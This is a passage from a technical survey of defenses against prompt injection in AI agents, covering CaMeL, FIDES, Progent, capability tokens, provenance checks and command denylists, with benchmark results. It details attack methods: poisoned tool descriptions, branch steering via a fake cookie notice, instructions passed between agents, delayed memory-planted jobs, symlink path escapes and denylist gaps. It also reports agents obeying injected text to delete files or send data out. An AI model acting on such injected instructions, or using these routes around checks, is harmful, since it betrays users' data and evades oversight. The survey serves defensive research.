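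The trusted information includes the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description like the one Invariant Labs wrote would reach the planning model directly, and CaMeL has no defense against that. The guarantee also requires accurate labels, policies that express what the user wants, and an interpreter without errors. Labels on a tool's replies cannot reveal what the tool keeps in its own memory, as Aun and colleagues' leaking text extractor showed.

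Garby, Gordon and Sands point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that CaMeL has no theorem showing that its label tracking is sound, although *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes CaMeL's security as provable. They also note that CaMeL's designers called formal proof a "crucial direction" for further work. The argument that outside text can't add steps is convincing without a formal proof, because the planning model finishes the program before the system reads any such text. The claims about labels depend on details of the interpreter, where Garby and colleagues found errors.

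### FIDES

CaMeL's planning model must anticipate everything in one program. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model choose one tool call at a time, like an ordinary agent. The host program keeps a label for the whole context window. When a tool returns a result, it shows the planning model any part that is no more secret and no less trusted than what the model has already read, and stores the rest in variables.

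The planning model can read a variable's contents, but the context window takes on that variable's label, and from then on the host program may refuse calls it would have allowed before. The planning model can also ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planning model needs only a yes or no from the quarantined model. If the answer is yes, the planning model has the quarantined model put the date and participants into a variable, then passes the variable to the calendar without reading it. FIDES labels each answer with its type, so a policy can let the agent act on an untrusted yes or no but not on an untrusted sentence. An attacker could still cause an unwanted event, but couldn't send the planning model an instruction through a yes or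 no.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential call only if nothing untrusted influenced the call or its arguments. The second allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The first policy can be relaxed for particular arguments. For example, a message may contain text from the web as long as a trusted source specified its recipient.

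Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES's tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, assuming that the model always gives the same output for the same input. Under this property, the agent cannot copy secret data into a public channel, but an observer may still learn something from which calls it makes. For example, if an agent emails a bank only when the user's balance is low, the email reveals that the balance is low. Full noninterference would prevent such leaks, but they reject it as too strict because it would essentially forbid public actions after the agent had read anything secret.

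### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have mostly compared these designs on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel service. To test security, researchers pair each task with attacks hidden in the tools' results. Code then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

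CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail*. Later tests by other researchers found larger drops in task completion.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without its policies. They compared it with Randori, an agent they built in a new programming language designed to track information. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, so the totals differ.

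| System | GPT-5.2: harmless tasks completed | GPT-5.2: attacks that succeeded | MiMo-v2.5: harmless tasks completed | MiMo-v2.5: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Turning on the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. Because there are so few distinct tasks, the margins of error on the completion rates are around 20 percentage points or more. The banking tasks are also unusually hard for this kind of design because many of them require the agent to follow instructions in a file, so 18 of 48 is consistent with the 77% for all four settings.

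The attack rates are low for two reasons. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 banking pairs of task and attack by whether the attack could work through a normal program for the user's task. In 97 pairs it could not, because the attack needed a tool call that the program would never contain. In the other 47, the attacker would only have to change a value. CaMeL without policies resisted nearly all of those too, which suggests that AgentDojo's attacks are not well suited to this target. An attacker who knew that a quarantined model was only extracting an address might write a more effective attack.

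Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in separate runs.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
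| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policies stopped every attack in both kinds of agent, so the benefit of FIDES's variables is that the agent can do more work under the same policies. FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

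The results showing zero successful attacks are a best case. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks, which Costa and colleagues examined and judged harmless or misclassified. The researchers also decided which data to distrust based on where AgentDojo places its attacks. A company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will appear.

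Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, describe a related design that gives the agent a reference number and a short summary in place of sensitive data. Code outside the agent carries out a consequential call only if the call exactly matches an approved request. In their own tests with GPT-4o mini, the design lowered the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.6%, but it also lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 70.1% to 60.8%.

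AgentDojo can no longer show how much CaMeL protects some newer models, because its attacks rarely succeed against them even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the benchmark's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks, and cite a public competition in which attackers beat every leading model tested.

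### Tasks whose steps depend on outside text

Alice's request suits CaMeL because the steps it requires are the same whatever the notes contain. If she had written "do whatever Bob asks in his last email", the planning model could not have written a useful program without reading the email. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks as having steps that depend on what the agent reads. The share is 5% for the workspace tasks and over 40% for banking and Slack.

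In their paper on design patterns, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they look for narrower agents that can. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Their six patterns achieve this by restricting the agent in different ways.

| Pattern | Restriction |
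|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent can trigger actions but never reads their results |
| Plan, then execute | The agent chooses its tool calls before reading outside text, which can then affect only the data in them |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as whether a file is an invoice |
| Dual model | The planning model handles outside text only through variables |
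| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program and the interpreter tracks its data, as in CaMeL |
| Context minimization | The host program removes text, such as the user's original message, once the agent no longer needs it |

A planning model can also cover more situations by writing more branches. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried this for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planning model wrote a complete program without seeing the screen, with branches for events such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The average program had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

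The design worked better than one might expect, but it was unreliable. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, the protected agent solved 62 of 109 tasks (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) when it had a single attempt. The planning model's quality mattered more than that of the model reading the screen, so better planners should narrow the gap.

Every extra branch also gives an attacker another path to choose, an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already contained a step for closing cookie notices, so the quarantined model returned the position of the fake one and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each click, but found attacks that got past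 both.

In the extreme case, the program permits any tool call. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In Garby and colleagues' tests without policies, CaMeL's planning model sometimes wrote a loop with a branch for each available tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose the calls. The first part of CaMeL's guarantee still held, because the file never added a step to the program, but it gave no protection in this case.

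AgentDojo may understate how much defenses reduce task completion in open-ended work. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defenses on AgentDojo and on a new set of more changeable tasks. Under attack, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed about half the tasks in each set. With every defense that used GPT-4o, the agent completed far fewer of the new tasks.

### Policies and approvals

Someone has to write CaMeL's policies and keep its labels up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues, quoted by Willison, list this work among the reasons that prompt injection is "not fully solved". Peters-Gill's group and Foerster's group both ran CaMeL without policies. Both groups include Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers. Peters-Gill and colleagues say that any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. Foerster and colleagues note that a rule about clicking means little unless the host program can tell what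 is under the cursor. Their experiments therefore test the separation of planning from reading, but not the labels.

A simple policy can also block the task it is meant to protect. People usually request a document because they don't have it, so Bob may not be among the launch plan's permitted readers. The policy would then block both the legitimate transfer and the hostile one. A policy that requires the address to come from a trusted source would also block both, because Bob's address comes from notes that others can edit. In either case, the assistant has to ask Alice.

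If CaMeL asks Alice questions often, she may stop reading them. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge the problem. But CaMeL can ask less often than an agent that requires approval for every message, and it can show Alice the exact file, the address and where each came from. None of these studies measured whether people make better decisions with that information.

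Garby and colleagues let the planning model make some exceptions itself. The program it writes before Randori reads any outside text can endorse particular data for a particular use, such as paying the amount in a bill that the user named. With the Qwen3.7-plus model, Randori completed 36 of 48 harmless tasks with endorsement and 30 without it. An attacker can't request an endorsement, because the program is already written when Randori reads the attacker's text, but the planning model may endorse more than it should.

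CaMeL also checks its policies one call at a time, so they are poorly suited to rules about a whole task, such as "close every incident ticket you open". A forbidden call near the end of a long program wastes all the work before it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, translates the program into a finite set of states and checks such rules before the first tool call. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it sends that path to the planning model, which uses it to write a new program. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

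### Leaks in the tracking

An interpreter can enforce a policy correctly and still attach the wrong label. Garby and colleagues describe an error in CaMeL that researchers have known about in other systems since the 1970s. In this version of their example, the balance is secret:

```
low  = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000: low = False
if low: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "hello")
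```

If the balance is above 10,000, the third line sets `low` to false, and CaMeL labels `low` secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` keeps its original value and its public label. The policy allows the email because the decision to send it is based on data labeled public. If the balance is lower, no email is sent. The outsider can therefore learn whether the balance is above 10,000, although no label shows that the secret affected the email.

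CaMeL can also leak information when it retries. If a policy blocks a program, ordinary code outside the interpreter starts another attempt, and the labels do not cover that code. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit of it, and repeated attempts could reveal all of it.

Neither leak gives an outsider an easy attack, because the outsider doesn't write the program. The leaks matter more if the planning model makes mistakes or the user has pasted in hostile text. Garby and colleagues' language prevents this kind of leak. They give a computer-checked proof that secrets cannot affect public results in any program written in the language, except by stopping the program from finishing. The proof covers programs that a model writes during the task, but it assumes that the developer has labeled the data sources correctly.

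A more practical leak arises when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie, a colleague, on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database treated the text as data, and so did the coordinating agent. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as a trusted user's instruction. That model wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the outside address.

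Willison warned about this mistake in 2023, but in his case a user pasted in the hostile text, whereas here an agent passes it on. Peters-Gill and colleagues address it by sending instructions and data separately. An interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model receives only the variables' names, not their values. In their benchmark, protecting each agent individually reduced the average attack rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every attack that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another in this way. No attack succeeded when instructions and data were sent separately.

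### Cost and the choice of model

CaMeL requires its planning model to write a correct program for data it has not seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact format of each tool's results to the tool's description, because the program must process those results without the planning model seeing them. On a set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Many failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result.

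CaMeL does much worse with small models. *CapLite* (Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, most of them small, and found that CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of episodes. In the alternative it proposes, code allows a call that changes something only if the user's request states every argument that determines whom or what the call affects. The model doesn't have to write a program or policy. No attack succeeded in 13,935 episodes, and the agent completed 29.0% of its tasks under attack, about the same as CaMeL's 27.2%, with 18% of the tokens. But this rule would block Alice's request, because she gave neither the name of the document nor Bob's address.

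The amount of extra computation depends heavily on the design. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it called the planning model again at every step with the full history. The two solved about the same share of tasks when given five attempts.

### False content within the policy

None of these designs checks whether a permitted value is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. The agent sends the summary to the right person, as the user asked, and no policy blocks it. A stricter policy could require trusted sources for the message as well as for the recipient, but then the agent couldn't summarize mail from outsiders.

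Both successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. The user asks the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. The planning model had endorsed the file before the agent opened it, because the user had asked the agent to follow it. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, the attack failed, but so did legitimate requests to pay from a file. CaMeL's designers encountered the same case in their tests and placed it outside the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. To catch this attack, the bank or the user would need other evidence of who should receive the money, such as an earlier payment to the same account.

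## Tests of capability tokens and checks on tool calls

Developers have to build the agent around an interpreter to use CaMeL's data labels. Alternatively, they can leave the agent as it is and check each tool call before it runs. The check might require a capability token, trace the sources behind the call, compare its arguments with a set of rules, or look for forbidden commands. All these checks can run in ordinary code outside the model. How much they protect depends on how well they describe the action the user wants to allow or prevent.

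### Permission by identity and permission by token

Under ordinary access control, a file service looks up who is making a request and what that person may do. If Alice's assistant logs in as Alice, it can delete anything she can delete. A service that uses capability tokens instead checks whether the token sent with the request covers this action on this file. The program running Alice's assistant can therefore get a token that covers only one job, and the assistant can't reach her other files even if the model follows instructions in hostile text.

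In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed a token whose permissions the holder can narrow but not widen. It relies on HMAC, a keyed hash function that computes a short tag from a secret key and a message. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the tag for a new message, and the tag does not reveal the key.

Suppose Alice wants her assistant to clear out a folder of temporary files. At 14:00 her host program requests a token from the file service, which has a secret key K. The service picks a random identifier n and computes

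t₀ = HMAC(K, n)

t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "action = delete")

t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "folder = /alice/temp")

t₃ = HMAC(t₂, "time < 14:10")

Each tag is the key for the next one. The token consists of n, the three restrictions (which Birgisson and colleagues call caveats) and the last tag, t₃. When a request arrives with the token, the service recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with t₃. It then checks that the request meets every restriction.

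| Request with this token | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete /alice/temp/draft.tmp at 14:03 | Allowed |
| Read /alice/temp/draft.tmp at 14:03 | Refused, because the token covers only deletion |
| Delete /alice/taxes/2025.pdf at 14:03 | Refused, because the file is in another folder |
| Delete /alice/temp/draft.tmp at 14:12 | Refused, because the token has expired |

Suppose the host program gives part of the job to a second agent, which should delete only draft.tmp. The host program computes t₄ = HMAC(t₃, "file = draft.tmp") and gives the second agent t₄ instead of t₃, along with the longer list of restrictions. It can do this without contacting the file service.

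The second agent can't undo this. To remove the restriction to one file, it would need t₃, which it can't work out from t₄. If it changes "14:10" to "15:10", the service's recomputed tag no longer matches. It can add "time < 15:10", but the service enforces both limits, so the earlier one still applies.

López-Alt (2013), in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, analyzed the design formally, and Birgisson and colleagues credit López-Alt with complete security proofs for three versions of it. The proofs concern forged and altered tokens, so they don't help if the second agent also has a copy of the broader token and can use that instead.

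Anyone who steals a macaroon can use it unless its restrictions prevent that. Birgisson and colleagues suggest lifetimes as short as a few seconds and restrictions that require fresh proof from another service, such as proof that a particular user is logged in. Only the service that issued an HMAC-based macaroon can verify it, because verification requires the secret key K, and anyone with K could issue new tokens.

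### Leong's sandbox test

In October 2026, Leong reported a test of an external reference monitor that checked signed memory records and tokens that allowed file deletion in one folder. The host program issued each token before calling the model, never showed it to the model, and compared the token's folder with the path in the model's tool call. Deletions that passed the check removed files from a real directory tree, which Leong compared before and after each trial.

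The test had 1,350 trials, divided equally among GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Situation | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, replayed or unsigned memory record | 750 | The host program rejected every record before calling the model |
| Signed record with a hostile request, no token | 150 | 123 attempts at a controlled action, none of which ran |
| Signed record with a request to delete outside the token's folder | 108 | 83 attempts aimed outside the folder, none of which ran |
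| Signed record with a hostile request to delete inside the folder | 42 | The agent deleted files in 31 trials |
| Legitimate request to delete inside the folder | 150 | The agent deleted files in 120 trials |
| Legitimate request to list or archive files | 150 | The agent called a tool in 146 trials, and no deletion ran |

The check rejected the 750 forged records because their tags were wrong. A wrong tag fails the comparison every time, so repeating the test adds little information. The model never ran in these trials, so they provide no evidence about its behavior.

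The 83 blocked attempts are more informative, because the models wrote the paths themselves. In 34 of them, the path started in the permitted folder but led outside it through a symbolic link, which is a folder entry that points to another location. An earlier version of Leong's check compared only the text of the path and would have allowed all 34. Files outside the folder would have disappeared in 28 of the 36 trials with such links. The new version follows the link before it compares locations.

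Leong calls the evaluation a functional-correctness test, which checks whether the code does what its designer intended. It does not measure how well the code resists a determined attacker. The requests to the agents with tokens came from only sixteen fixed texts, which nobody revised after a failure. Leong did not test whether an attacker who knew about the folder check could get around it by stealing a token or the signing key, or by changing a file's location between the check and the deletion.

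The sandbox's file-listing tool passed the path the model supplied to the operating system without checking the folder. Gemini 2.5 Pro also made three calls to a code-execution tool that the monitor did not control, but the sandbox did not contain that tool.

Leong assembled another 473 attacks, but 440 of them never reached the monitor. The other 33 exposed one flaw. The monitor was meant to reject old records, but it accepted one dated ten minutes in the future because it calculated a negative age. Only someone able to sign records could have exploited the flaw, but it shows that code can make the same wrong decision every time.

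### Harm within a valid scope

The 31 deletions inside the folder matter as much as the 83 blocked attempts. The record had a valid signature, the token covered the folder, and the monitor applied its rules correctly. The agent still deleted files because of a hostile instruction in 74% of the trials (95% confidence interval: 59% to 85%).

That figure may be too low. The test limited each model response to 500 tokens, which cut off many of Claude Sonnet 5's tool calls and made the system look both safer and less useful than it was. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, hostile deletions rose from 31 to 36 of 42 trials, and legitimate deletions rose from 120 to 144 of 150.

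A narrower token reduces the possible damage. If Alice wants to delete three of the 200 files in her temporary folder, a token for only those three avoids exposing the other 197 for the ten minutes that a folder token would last. But someone must choose the three files before hostile text can affect the choice. If the assistant reads the files to decide which are obsolete and then requests a token for its selection, an attacker who misleads it can get a valid token for the wrong files.

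Zheng and Yang's system issues a single-use permit for one exact operation, including its destination. It carried out no harmful action in 2,560 simulated attacks, completed all 700 harmless tasks, and referred another 200 ambiguous tasks for a further decision. Zheng and Yang built both the attacks and the checks, and they caution that the results do not estimate the chance of a real attack. They also do not try to prove that the user intended the right task.

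A capability token can't show whether the user intended a particular tool call. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to delete report.tmp in one run, and a planted note leads the assistant to delete it in another. The tool call, the token and the time are the same in both runs, so a check that uses only those can't allow Alice's deletion and block the attacker's. To distinguish them, the host program needs other evidence, such as where the instruction came from or Alice's answer when asked to confirm the deletion. Rashidi lists this problem, "permitted but not intended now", as one of four recurring causes of security problems in coding agents.

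### Provenance in the prompt and in code

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) examines attacks in which the instruction arrives long before the harm. An attacker sends an email recommending a daily "health check" for the computer and giving a web address where the results should be sent. The agent saves a summary in its memory. Days later its owner says, "set up that daily health-check we got the email about", and the agent creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address.

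The host program could record the source of every piece of text and act on it in either of two ways. It could put the sources in the context window and tell the model to refuse actions that rest on untrusted ones. Or it could keep the records outside the model and let code decide. Let S(a) be the set of sources behind an action a, and let T be the set of sources the owner trusts. The code allows a consequential action only if

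S(a) ⊆ T, or the owner has approved exactly a.

The approval contains a hash of the action's details, including its destination. It expires, works only once, and arrives through a channel the model can't write to. In the example, the memory came from an untrusted sender, so the code blocks the scheduled job until the owner approves it with that web address as its destination.

The code can't determine which words influenced the model, so S(a) includes the sources of everything that has been in the context window during the session. The model therefore can't remove an instruction's source from S(a) by rewriting the instruction. But once Alice's assistant reads an outsider's invitation, she has to approve every email it sends for the rest of the session, even one to Bob that has nothing to do with the invitation.

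The evidence for the paper's main claims varies.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A warning in the prompt does not reliably stop the attack | In 19 of 20 trials, one unnamed model created the attacker's job despite the warning. In a two-stage version, it did so in 7 of 10. |
| The code applies the rule correctly | The software passed 42 tests, but only five of the ten planned checkpoints are connected to an agent's code. |
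| No consequential action influenced by an untrusted source runs without approval | A proof that relies on seven assumptions, including that every relevant read and write passes through a checkpoint |
| The system stops real attacks without blocking too much useful work | None yet. Maloyan and Namiot have planned a study. |

The 20 trials used the actual security warning from the open-source agent OpenClaw. The warning failed in this case, but the paper reports no trials without it, so the results don't show whether it helped. The owner had asked for the health check in the email, so the model may have treated the attacker's address as part of the request.

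Of the 42 software tests, 13 check only that particular lines of OpenClaw's code are where the paper says they are. Others replay the attack and confirm that the new code blocks it. The case for enforcing provenance in code therefore rests mostly on argument. As with a signature check, hostile wording can't change the result of a provenance check, as long as the recorded sources are correct and every action must go through the check.

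### Progent's rules for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for what an agent may do in each task. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and ordinary code blocks any call that no rule allows.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first rules let the agent only search for that email. Alice's email contains a request to post a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes new rules that allow reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The agent tries to do so, but the code blocks the call because no rule allows it to send email.

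A hostile email could also persuade the model to add a rule for sending mail. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. Any policy that allows new calls needs approval, given by a person or through a setting chosen in advance. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of allowed calls cannot grow without this approval.

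In tests with GPT-4o, Progent lowered the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, it lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. But the researchers had set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore did not contribute to these results, which mainly show that the model wrote good rules.

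Most of the improvement on AgentDojo came from the rules the model wrote from the user's request alone, before it had read any outside text. These rules lowered the attack rate to 2.5%. With a person reviewing the initial rules and every expansion of them, no attack succeeded, although the researchers assumed the reviewer had strong security awareness. Only 6% of updates to the rules were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to approve.

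Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks designed to make the model loosen its rules, which raised the attack success rate only slightly. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a different legitimate hotel, because Progent does not try to stop harm within the permissions a task needs. On ASB, most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

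*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results may loosen those policies. Requiring approval prevents this only if the approver can recognize a bad expansion. The solver can determine that a policy has become broader, but not whether the task requires the broader policy. In the Slack example, both the legitimate request for more permissions and the hostile one came from an email.

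### What the denylist figure measures

Progent blocks calls that no rule allows. Many coding agents also use a denylist to block particular commands. In the study of CLAUDE.md files, Yan writes that "shipped command denylists are 69.0 to 98.6% fragile" and cites Rashidi's review. The figures come from Chen and Lin's *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026), where they have a narrower meaning.

Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from public GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They considered seven operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting or copying a file, and changing its permissions or owner. For each operation, they took the lists that block at least one command that can perform it and calculated

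fragile share = lists that miss at least one other command for the operation / all lists that block at least one.

The share ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation. It is not the percentage of attacks that would succeed or of commands that a typical list misses.

The word "shipped" is also misleading, because the lists came from the projects' own settings files, not from the companies that make the agents. About 95% of the projects had fewer than 100 GitHub stars. Chen and Lin separately examined one list that does ship with a product, as part of Claude Code's auto mode. Commands on that list go to a model for review, so that a user's own settings can't approve them automatically. The list left out a common text-processing program that can also run other programs.

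One project's denylist blocks six commands that can display files containing passwords and other settings, but it omits standard commands for copying and comparing files, which can also display them. To find such gaps, Chen and Lin had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the documentation for the commands on a standard Linux system and suggest ways to perform each operation. Software then ran the suggestions in a sandbox and checked the result, for example by looking for planted text in the output. It counted only commands that passed this check, and there are probably others that the model did not suggest.

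Chen and Lin assume that an author who blocks one command for an operation wants to prevent the whole operation. Some authors may only want to prevent a common accident, and a short list can help with that. Authors may also omit some commands deliberately. Commands that could perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. But an attacker needs only one omitted command, regardless of why it was omitted.

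A blocklist meant to prevent reading would need an average of 217 more commands to be complete, and one meant to prevent deletion would need 54 more. Many of those commands have ordinary uses, so blocking them would also interfere with legitimate work.

Agents often ask the user to approve commands that are on neither the denylist nor a list of approved commands. According to a Claude Code figure cited by Chen and Lin, users accept 93% of approval requests. This gives little reason to expect users to catch harmful commands that a denylist misses, though it doesn't prove that they are careless, since most requests may be harmless.

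A denylist runs outside the model, but it can fail even when it applies its rules perfectly, because it identifies an action by the text of a command. Leong's earlier folder check had the same weakness because it compared the text of a path, not the location of the file. A check at the point where the effect occurs avoids this problem. If the operating system stops the agent's programs from opening the password file, no command they use will open it. This also blocks legitimate work that needs the file, such as testing the program with its real settings.
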